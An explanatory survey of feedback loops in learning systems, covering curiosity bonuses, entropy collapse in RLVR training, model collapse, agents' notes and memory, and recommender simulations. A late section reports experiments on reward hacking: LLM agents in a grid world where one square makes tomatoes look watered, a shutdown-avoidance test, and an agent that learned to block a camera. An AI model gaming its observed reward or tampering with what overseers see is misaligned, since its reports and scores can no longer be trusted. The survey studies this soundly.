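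### Curiosity and the noisy television

In some tasks an agent may act for a long time before it receives any reward. Designers often add a bonus for curiosity, so that the agent explores in the meantime. The simplest version rewards the agent for its prediction errors, on the assumption that it will predict badly wherever it has something to learn.

Some things stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them. Suppose a screen shows a 0 or a 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, so an agent whose reward is its squared error receives 0.25 on every step. A new corridor might start with an error of 1 that halves with each visit, which gives the agent never more than 2 in total. The screen gives that much in eight steps and continues to give 0.25 on each step after that. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also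 calls it a stochastic trap.

This is a pursued incentive that the designer built in. Like uncertainty sampling in active learning, the bonus favours whatever is hardest to predict, even if there is nothing to learn from it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, soon noticed the problem and suggested rewarding the reduction in error instead. The random screen then gives no reward, since the agent's predictions never improve. A later method, by Deepak Pathak and colleagues, filtered out parts of the image that had nothing to do with the agent's actions, including any television the agent couldn't affect. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues defeated the filter by giving the agent a remote control. The agent's own actions could then produce the unpredictable changes, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy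 TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains.

Burda and colleagues' next method, described in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), trains one neural network to reproduce the output of another, whose weights are random and never change. The bonus is the difference between the two outputs, so it does not require predicting the future. The correct output for a given image is fixed, so the error should shrink as the agent sees more images like it. In a test with handwritten digits, the error on new examples of a digit was lower when the training data included more examples of that digit.

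This method became popular but has its own weaknesses. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that the bonus fades as the trained network learns to match the fixed one everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the size of the bonus, unlike a count of visits, has no clear meaning, and that nobody can predict how quickly it will shrink. The agent could also keep earning a novelty bonus by watching a television that never repeats a picture.

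Other methods try to distinguish between what the agent could learn and what nobody could. *How to Stay Curious* estimates how much of the prediction error is irreducible noise and discounts it, which would ideally reduce the random screen's bonus from 0.25 to 0. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) gives the agent a bonus for errors in predicting its future reward instead of its next observation, so a noisy television attracts the agent only if what it shows affects the reward. This brings the bonus closer to the value of information.

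### When a language model trains on its own attempts

Developers improve language models at mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model thus produces its own training data, and a method it never tries gets no reward. (Agents whose weights stay fixed can also affect their later inputs, through the text they write and then read.)

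In 2025 several groups reported that this training reduces the variety of a model's attempts. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured variety by the entropy of the model's choice of each token, the word or piece of a word that it writes next. Across 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, entropy fell quickly towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in test scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The test score R and the entropy H closely followed the curve

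R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and its training data. When the entropy runs out, the score can rise no further than b − a. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted scores over the next 200 to within about one percentage point on average. They note that other researchers, using different models or data from outside the model, saw different patterns.

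A small example shows how variety disappears. A model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 30%. Both methods are correct and earn a reward of 1. Policy-gradient training, on which the usual methods build, changes each option's logit, the number that determines its probability, in proportion to

(probability of the option) × (its reward − the average reward)

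The average reward is 0.7. Method A's logit therefore rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 times the step size, but method B's rises by only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 times, because the model tries it less often. With a step size of 5, the probabilities change as follows:

| | Method A | Method B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| After the update | 87% | 7% | 6% |

The success rate rises from 70% to 94%, yet the model uses a correct method less often than before. Cui and colleagues found that, in general, entropy falls when the model's likelier choices are also the better ones, and rises when rare choices turn out well. Throughout training, the likelier choices were usually the better ones.

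In this example, the model loses method B as a by-product. It would score just as well with any split between A and B, so it gains nothing by dropping B. If B were less reliable than A, dropping it would raise the score, so the model would have an incentive to do so.

### Attempts to preserve variety

The traditional remedy for entropy collapse is an entropy bonus. Cui and colleagues found that small bonuses had little effect and a large one made entropy rise out of control. An intermediate bonus kept entropy stable but didn't improve the model. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reviews work finding that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, only delays the collapse.

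Cui and colleagues found that a very small share of tokens causes most of the loss of entropy. One of their methods leaves a few of these tokens out of each update, and the other penalises large changes to them. On seven mathematics tests, the better method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 38.6 to 40.6, and that of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8 to 52.2. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the loss mainly to tokens in better-than-average attempts, and adjusts their weight.

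However, high entropy is not valuable in itself. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods on two sizes of model and found that the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. Failed attempts had higher entropy than successful ones, so entropy may fall partly because the model makes fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues also counted the distinct strategies among correct solutions and found some narrowing in every trained model they could measure. When they tested one of Cui and colleagues' remedies, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the model's answers ran up to the length limit, and accuracy did not recover.

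*Rebellious Student* (2026) similarly objects that most remedies reward superficial differences between attempts. Its method finds where the model departed from a teacher's suggestion and still reached the right answer, and encourages those departures.

### Does the training teach anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether this training enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. For example, if training raises the success rate on one problem from 5% to 50% and lowers it on another from 5% to 1%, average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5% to 25.5%, but average pass@64 falls from 96% to 74%.

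In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported such a fall and argued that the training does not extend a model's abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) draws the same conclusion from a test of one 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the fall would amount to a single problem on a test of 30.

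Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in the total number of problems a model can solve hides real gains. During training, a 7-billion-parameter model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable for it. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

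Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Training typically uses eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is probably around 1/8, so pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is already almost 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the model's choice of methods. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on two hard tests.

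Their practical method gives most weight to those unsolved problems. It matched or beat the original model's pass@256 on all four tests, but had slightly lower single-attempt accuracy than the best standard method. Stopping after five passes also avoided much of the loss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that its remedy helps mostly by keeping the model able to solve problems that the original could sometimes solve.

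Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in an attempt where the variety is lost. They used number puzzles in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, because a computer can list every solution to each puzzle. The table shows results for one 3-billion-parameter model. Coverage is the share of all solutions that the model found in 320 attempts per puzzle.

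| Training step | pass@1 | pass@64 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 11.1% |

Coverage rose at first, mostly because the untrained model seldom wrote answers in a valid format, and then fell by two thirds. Most of the change was in how the model began its solutions. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation of a neglected type of solution, the trained model completed it 21% of the time, compared with 2% when it had to start on its own. It could still carry out these solutions but had almost stopped beginning them, much as a greedy algorithm stops trying an option after a poor start.

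This kind of loss is partly reversible. Blending some of the late model's layers with those from step 50 raised coverage by 37% without reducing single-attempt accuracy. The narrowing also depends on the training method. A model trained on worked solutions kept more than twice the coverage. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that evolution strategies, which test random changes to a model's weights, preserve broader coverage than a standard reinforcement-learning method.

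By late 2026, the evidence indicated that this training can make some new problems solvable. It also confirmed that standard training often makes a model lose solutions it once had. Most of these experiments trained open models with no more than 14 billion parameters on mathematics, so they don't show how the gains and losses compare in larger models.

### Training on text that models wrote

Models can also affect the data their successors learn from. People publish text written by language models, and developers train new models on text collected from the web. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the resulting deterioration "model collapse". Rare content disappears from the output first, and eventually the output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data.

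Three kinds of error accumulate over the generations. A finite sample can miss rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. The first is enough by itself to eliminate rare items. If 1% of sentences use a certain word, a random sample of 100 sentences leaves it out with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A model that copies the sample's frequencies exactly will then never produce the word, and neither will any model trained only on its output. If this continues, eventually only one item remains. The probability that a given item is the one that remains equals its share of the original data, by the same martingale argument used to calculate how often the seller got stuck.

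Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a language model of 125 million parameters. They trained the first generation on Wikipedia articles and each later generation on text produced by the one before it. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles brought perplexity down to 34. Over later generations with no real text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

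*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replies that developers normally keep old data. It finds that collapse no longer occurs if each generation adds its output to the real data and everything earlier models produced. To see why, suppose each generation estimates an average using the same number of new samples from the previous model. Each new batch adds some random error. If the new samples replace the old ones, every generation adds a full unit of error variance. If they are added to the old ones, they make up only 1/n of the data in generation n and add 1/n² units.

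| Generation | Error variance if new data replace old | Error variance if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

With accumulation the error never exceeds 1.65 units, but it is still larger than the 1 unit from the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes how, more generally, a model trained on the growing mixture can end up worse than one trained only on real data. Larger samples also help. In the example, doubling the sample size every generation would keep the error below 2 units even if the new data replaced the old. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies how much data is needed to prevent collapse in this way.

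Model collapse is a by-product in all of these experiments. Each generation fits the data it receives, and no score rewards a model for making its successor's data narrower. The outcome depends mainly on what people do with the data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) describes training only on the previous model's output as a worst case that is unlikely in practice. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that keeping the old data alongside the new prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and a 2026 finding that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse.

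## Language-model agents that write their own later inputs

A language model can influence what it reads later even if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The text it reads before each output, called its context, includes text it has already written. When a model works as an agent, a surrounding program carries out the commands the model writes, such as a web search or a code test, and adds each command and its result to the context. According to *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026), the system keeps assembling, modifying and compressing this context as the agent works. If the record grows too long to fit, the model may have to write notes or a summary to replace it.

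The agent's full record corresponds to the history in a POMDP, and its summary of that record takes the place of the belief state. Unlike a belief state updated by Bayes' rule, the summary may leave out useful facts or include false ones, and the agent still acts on it. Even a complete record is of little use if the agent never took informative actions.

### Trying too few options

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bandit problems written as text. In the main problem, one of five buttons paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. Each round, the model read a description of the task and a record of its earlier presses, then chose a button. With the plainest prompt, in more than 60% of 20 runs, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a handful of times in 500 rounds. In most of the other runs, it pressed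 that button almost every time.

Of the combinations of model and prompt that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried, only one explored well. It used GPT-4, a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step before answering, and a summary in place of the raw record. An ordinary program calculated the summary, which listed how often the model had pressed each button and the average payoff. This version ignored the best button throughout the second half of a run in only 3% of its 40 runs, each 200 rounds long. The figure was 12% with the raw record and 47% for a greedy algorithm. Some other versions explored too much. When GPT-4 had to state a probability for each button instead of naming one, it kept pressing all five about equally often.

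The median reward over a few short runs can hide a failure to explore, because a greedy agent that happens to find the best option early loses no reward by trying worse ones. On a scale where always pressing the best button earns 1 and never pressing it earns 0, the plain version of GPT-4 had a median reward of 0.63 after 100 rounds, compared with 0.47 for Thompson sampling. Yet in half of its ten runs, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds.

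Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied why language models explore too little, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Each model had 50 presses to spread across ten buttons. When reasoning step by step, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40% of the buttons, and the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters each tried 65%. Without the reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models seldom tried a new button after the first ten presses.

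The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if that action's reward was low. Schmied and colleagues showed this by giving it invented histories in which one action recurred up to 100 times. With many repetitions, it chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. In a real run, each press of a button would make the smallest model more likely to press it again.

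The largest model failed even when it knew a better method. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out and follow UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average payoff, with a larger bonus for options it has tried less. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but even then it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried more often (58%) than the one it had calculated to be right (21%). When the experimenters made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, which shows that it could use evidence it would not have collected by itself.

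Fine-tuning made the models explore more, so how much a model explores in its context depends partly on what its training rewarded. After 30,000 rounds of reinforcement learning on bandit problems, the share of buttons the smallest model tried had risen by 12 percentage points, although a third of the way through it was trying fewer than before training. Adding a training reward of 1 for trying each new button raised the share from about 50% to 70%. A model trained to imitate UCB did about as well as UCB.

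The same fault appears in later models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times which of two other agents should do a job. It usually committed to one within the first few rounds, sometimes to the worse one, and never reconsidered. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that names can have a similar effect. After nine turns, Qwen3-8B had a normalised regret of 0.01 when the options' ordinal names pointed to the right choice and 0.95 when the names were misleading. In both cases it tried little more than one option on average. The payoffs did not vary randomly, so trying each option once would have shown which was best.

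### Close to what is already in the context

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested how well five more capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments. The tasks came from seven existing datasets and included designing proteins and finding good conditions for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed three to ten experiments, and the researchers looked up the results and added them to its context.

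The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. But the experiments they proposed were more similar to earlier ones than those proposed by every statistical method in the comparison except one, which randomly changes a single feature of the best candidate so far. Akke and colleagues had another language model rate how strongly each piece of reasoning favoured exploration. The ratings did not correlate with two measures of the chosen experiments' novelty and correlated only weakly with a third. Explicitly instructing the models to explore made no difference.

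To find out whether the context caused this, Akke and colleagues gave the models a statistical tool that estimated how good each candidate was and how uncertain that estimate was. The tool moved the models' choices about halfway towards those of methods designed to seek uncertainty. When the researchers also removed the earlier results from the context, so that the models could learn from them only through the tool, the models explored about as much as Thompson sampling. This is good evidence that seeing the results kept the models' choices close to earlier ones, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that can't see the results must also rely more on the tool's recommendations. Akke and colleagues reply that the models' stated intentions matched their choices better when the results were hidden, which following the tool wouldn't by itself explain.

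Removing the history had no clear overall effect on the quality of the candidates the models found. Staying close to known results may be sensible where good candidates resemble one another, and the models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets. So the experiments show that the models explore less than they plan to, but not how much this hurts their results.

Other tests show that recent models can learn a great deal from experiments they choose. *ExplorationBench* (2026) puts them in invented worlds with a misleading manual. One world is a small programming language whose interpreter secretly transforms every whole number, so a command to print 100 prints 127. A model has four rounds to write and run test programs, then attempts 70 new tasks without running anything. The table shows the share it solved.

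| System | Before exploring | Best of three runs | Average run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.4% | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% |

Systems that had the same number of turns but couldn't run programs solved at most 11%, so the gains came from the evidence that running programs provided. Runs of the same system differed widely, which suggests that much depends on which tests it happens to try. More exploration didn't always help, since 6 of the 30 runs in this world ended at least 3 points below a score they had reached earlier.

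*ExplorationBench* also replayed to each system the tests from its own best run, instead of letting it choose new ones. Nine of the ten systems then scored lower. This may mean that choosing a test helps a system learn from it, but some of the drop would occur even if choosing made no difference, because the comparison sets the best of three free-exploration runs against a single replay.

In the bandit tasks, the prompt asks for the highest total reward, so the agents have an incentive to explore but fail to act on it. Their training may have rewarded something else. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) points out that developers usually optimise agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, which gives them little reason to explore. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured exploration by leaving agents in simulated environments for up to 100 steps with no task. Qwen3-4B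 found 28.5% of the places, objects and other features on the researchers' checklist. After reinforcement learning on tasks in such environments, it found 18.8%. The training could improve the agent's score while making it gather less information, much as training reduced the variety of solutions in the last section's experiments.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent that collects enough evidence may still go wrong because its context also contains its earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that needs no exploration or planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives a number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common words. On each turn it receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

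A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, it has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. Nearly all the models that Sinha and colleagues tested were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, none with up to 32 billion parameters had even a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't account for.

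The context gets longer with each turn and accumulates the model's mistakes, so either the length or the mistakes could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They always measured accuracy at turn 100, so the number of earlier turns stayed the same. They counted an answer as correct if it updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

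Even with a flawless record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length did some harm. Adding errors to the record reduced their accuracy further. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a flawless record, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Making the model larger therefore solved the problem of length, at least over 100 turns, but not the problem of errors in the record.

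Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because developers first train language models to predict how a text continues. A record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a model follows correct examples.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect. With this reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The program also deletes each turn's reasoning before the next turn, so the model works out each answer afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Ordinary models asked to reason step by step still became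 less accurate as the share of errors rose.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) followed up this work by tracking several parts of a task at once. The models had to process each new item and keep a counter, which they wrote down and read back from their own earlier output at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text into the context disrupted the counter far more than it disrupted work on the current item.

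Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to check its previous total before each answer. This improved the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled their contexts sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed faster. It hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made mistakes in the checking itself. In the other, they showed the model only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate.

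Deleting old turns works well here because the next answer depends only on the last total and the new word. But it also removes the evidence needed to repair an earlier mistake. If the total is wrong by 10 after turn 20, a model that sees only the last few turns will still be wrong by 10 at the end, even if it does every later addition correctly. A model that can see all the words could in principle redo the sum from the start and find the error.

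The same problem seems to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that agents had kept repeating earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of success. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are rough, because it is often unclear which step was wrong. An agent may also repeat a poor search because it has no better idea, regardless of what its context contains.

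Nothing in the running-sum task rewards errors. An error-free record would raise the model's score, so the model has an incentive to keep errors out of its later inputs. Because it can't edit its earlier answers, it can do this only by answering correctly now.

### Notes that lose information

Other agents do control part of what they will read. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes tools that developers provide for this, including files where an agent can store and edit its own notes. It also describes programs that delete old material from the context by fixed rules, and code that processes the results of several commands and passes on only what the agent needs.

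An agent that rewrites its own notes can end up performing worse than it would with no notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a test in which a model solved a series of tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday applications such as email, and rewrote all its notes after each task. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

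Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. The example is a single case, but they also compared rewriting with a safer method across a set of tasks. In their method, the model writes a few short new items after each task, such as a useful strategy or a common mistake. Ordinary code adds these items to the existing list and merges duplicates, so the model never has to reproduce the whole list. Each item also has counters that record how often it helped or did harm.

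On the easier AppWorld tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 53.3% without notes, 56.9% when it rewrote its notes each time, and 70.3% when it added items to them. Most of the benefit of the notes therefore came from adding items instead of rewriting, though the longer notes made the agent's context about twice as long.

Adding items prevents the loss of good notes, but it can also preserve bad ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a model label financial data. It scored 70.7% without notes and 78.3% with them. They then had another model insert harmful advice. The score fell only to 76.1% when this happened at every fifth step, but to 66.7% when it happened at every step.

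Notes can hurt performance even when nobody inserts harmful advice, because an agent without reliable feedback can't tell which of its conclusions belong in them. When the model took notes on the same task as it went along and never saw the right answers, it scored 67.3%, again worse than with no notes. On AppWorld, it improved greatly without the right answers because it could see whether its code had run.

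### Stored examples that pass on errors

Some agents keep a library of past tasks and their own answers instead of notes. When a new task arrives, a program finds the most similar old ones and puts them in the context as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing code, one plans the path of a car, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely all three tended to copy the stored answer.

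Suppose an agent always copies from the latest record in its library. It answers correctly 90% of the time if that record is correct and 40% of the time if it is wrong. If the agent starts from a correct record and stores every answer, its success rate falls from 90% on the first task to 85% on the second and 82.5% on the third, and eventually settles at 80%. If a judge lets only correct answers into the library, the rate stays at 90%. If the judge instead accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the rate settles at about 87%.

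Xiong and colleagues compared several rules for storing records. In some versions a language model judged each new answer, and in others the researchers compared it with the correct answer, to imitate careful human checking. They also tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results, according to the same judge.

| Records in the library | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
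|---|---|---|---|
| The starting examples only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new answer as well | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| New answers that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| New answers that pass a check against the truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

All three agents did worse when they stored every answer than when they stored nothing new, though the third did only slightly worse. To check whether errors in the library were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but with the correct path in each. It did better immediately. When the agent stored every answer, or only those the language model approved, the gap between the original and corrected runs widened over successive tasks, as it would if mistakes were passing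 from one record to the next.

Deletion helped when the judge was accurate. When the judge was a language model, deletion lowered the scores of the driving and network agents, because the judge sometimes threw out good examples. The better results also depend on access to the true answers, which an agent at work usually doesn't have, so they are stronger evidence of what careful selection could achieve than of what an agent could achieve alone.

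Deleting records with a simple rule that removed rarely used ones also cut the health-records agent's library from 1,012 entries to 302, with no loss of accuracy under the accurate judge. A smaller library would be enough for most of these agents if someone could tell which records to keep.

The researchers' rules, not the agents, determined what was stored, and the agents had no way to give up a little accuracy on one task to leave a better example for the next. A developer could create an incentive to make that trade by scoring an agent on a whole series of tasks and letting it choose its own records. In the methods tested here, a separate judge is responsible for the quality of the library.

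### When a false input would pay

In most of these experiments, better inputs would have raised the agent's score, so the damage to its inputs was a side effect. An agent has a reason to spoil its inputs only if its score depends on what it observes and its observations can make the world look better than it is, as with the delusion box.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in a small world with this property. The world comes from a set of grid worlds that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017 for studying the safety of learning programs. The agent walks around a garden and waters tomatoes, which dry out again. While it stands on one particular square, every tomato looks watered. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, and a hidden score counts those that really are.

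| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao write that the large gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But the gaps don't show that the models did so because it increased their reward. The prompt described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal or the reward, so the models couldn't learn from it that making the tomatoes look watered would be rewarded. A model could have gotten the maximum observed reward, about 55, by going to the special square and staying there. GPT-5-mini got about a quarter of that. An agent moving around with no clear aim would also step on the square now and then.

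Another result shows that such scores reveal little about motives. In a world that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost perfectly on safety, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that switches it off for an object to collect. In a third world, where the agent should drive a boat around a course, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, so some of its earlier failure came from not knowing the goal.

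Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models with reinforcement learning, which can show whether a reward produces a behaviour. Observed rewards rose, while hidden scores failed to improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to too little exploration, because the models could already earn some reward at the start and settled on that behaviour before finding a safer one. But they trained the models in four worlds other than the tomato garden, so this result doesn't concern false observations.

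None of these experiments shows a language-model agent degrading its own inputs because doing so raised its score. The clearest case of learned tampering in a grid world is still the one Heath examined, in which an agent learned to block a camera through ordinary reinforcement learning. In a similar test for language models, researchers would tell the agent how it earns its score, then compare its behavior in a garden where the special square raises that score with its behavior in one where the square only changes what the agent sees. If agents used the square more in the first garden, the higher score would be the likely reason.

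## Simulations of recommendation and policing

In a simulation, researchers set the customers' preferences or the crime rates themselves, so they can measure how far the data drift from the true values. They can't do this with real records alone, because a shop's records don't show what customers would have bought if it had recommended something else, and police records omit crimes that nobody noticed or reported. But a simulation's results can depend largely on how the researchers assume people respond to recommendations or patrols.

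### Retraining on behaviour the recommender shaped

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose preferences never changed. Ten new items appeared at each step, and each user picked one item they had not picked before. Users knew 98% of an item's value to them on average, but they multiplied that known value by n^−0.8, where n was the item's position in the list, and picked the item with the highest result. A user would therefore pick the tenth item over the first only if its known value was more than 6.3 times as high.

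Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that had access to every item's true value to every user. The four common types rank items by overall popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends chose, or by patterns in who chose what (matrix factorisation). To measure how alike two users had become, the researchers divided the number of items both had picked by the number at least one of them had picked. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each pair's overlap with the same pair's overlap under ideal recommendations.

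When the recommenders trained only once, after 50 steps, users became slightly more alike than they did under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. All four common methods made users more alike than the ideal recommender did when they retrained at each of 90 steps. The excess grew with further retraining, with no matching gain in value to the users. Users who lost the most value also tended to have become the most like their nearest neighbour. This doesn't prove that the similarity caused the loss, since a recommender that misjudges someone's tastes could produce both.

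None of these recommenders planned ahead, so the narrowing was a by-product of retraining. Retraining treated every pick as evidence of what a user liked, although the ranking had partly caused the pick. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the data to account for the ranking's influence, which made users' picks less alike and increased the value users received.

People can become more alike even while each person's choices become more varied. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated shoppers using five years of Amazon purchases by 2,191 people. The simulated shoppers bought a recommended item with a fixed probability and otherwise chose from a mixture of bestsellers, products they had bought before and random new ones. Individual purchases became more varied, but total sales became concentrated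 on fewer products. Suppose three shoppers each buy a single, different product. If a recommender persuades all three to spend half their money on the same bestseller, each now buys two products instead of one, but the bestseller takes half of all sales. Whether the shoppers' baskets became more alike over time depended on the recommendation algorithm.

### Interests that change with exposure

Chaney and colleagues' users changed only their behaviour. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let interests change as well. A number μ describes the user's interest in an item, and the user clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ). A click then raises μ by an amount δ, and a failure to click lowers it by δ. The expected change each time the user sees the item is

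δ × (2 × probability of a click − 1)

With δ = 0.01 and μ = 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by 0.0046 on average. With μ = −1, it falls by the same amount, so liking and dislike both tend to grow stronger.

Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. It is weakly degenerate if it eventually passes every bound but may come back, and strongly degenerate if it moves away for good. If the recommender shows an item forever, weak degeneracy requires little more than that interest has some chance of rising whenever it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling whenever it is below. Strong degeneracy follows if each change is also limited in size and interest rises on average by at least a fixed amount when it is high and falls on average by at least that amount when it is low.

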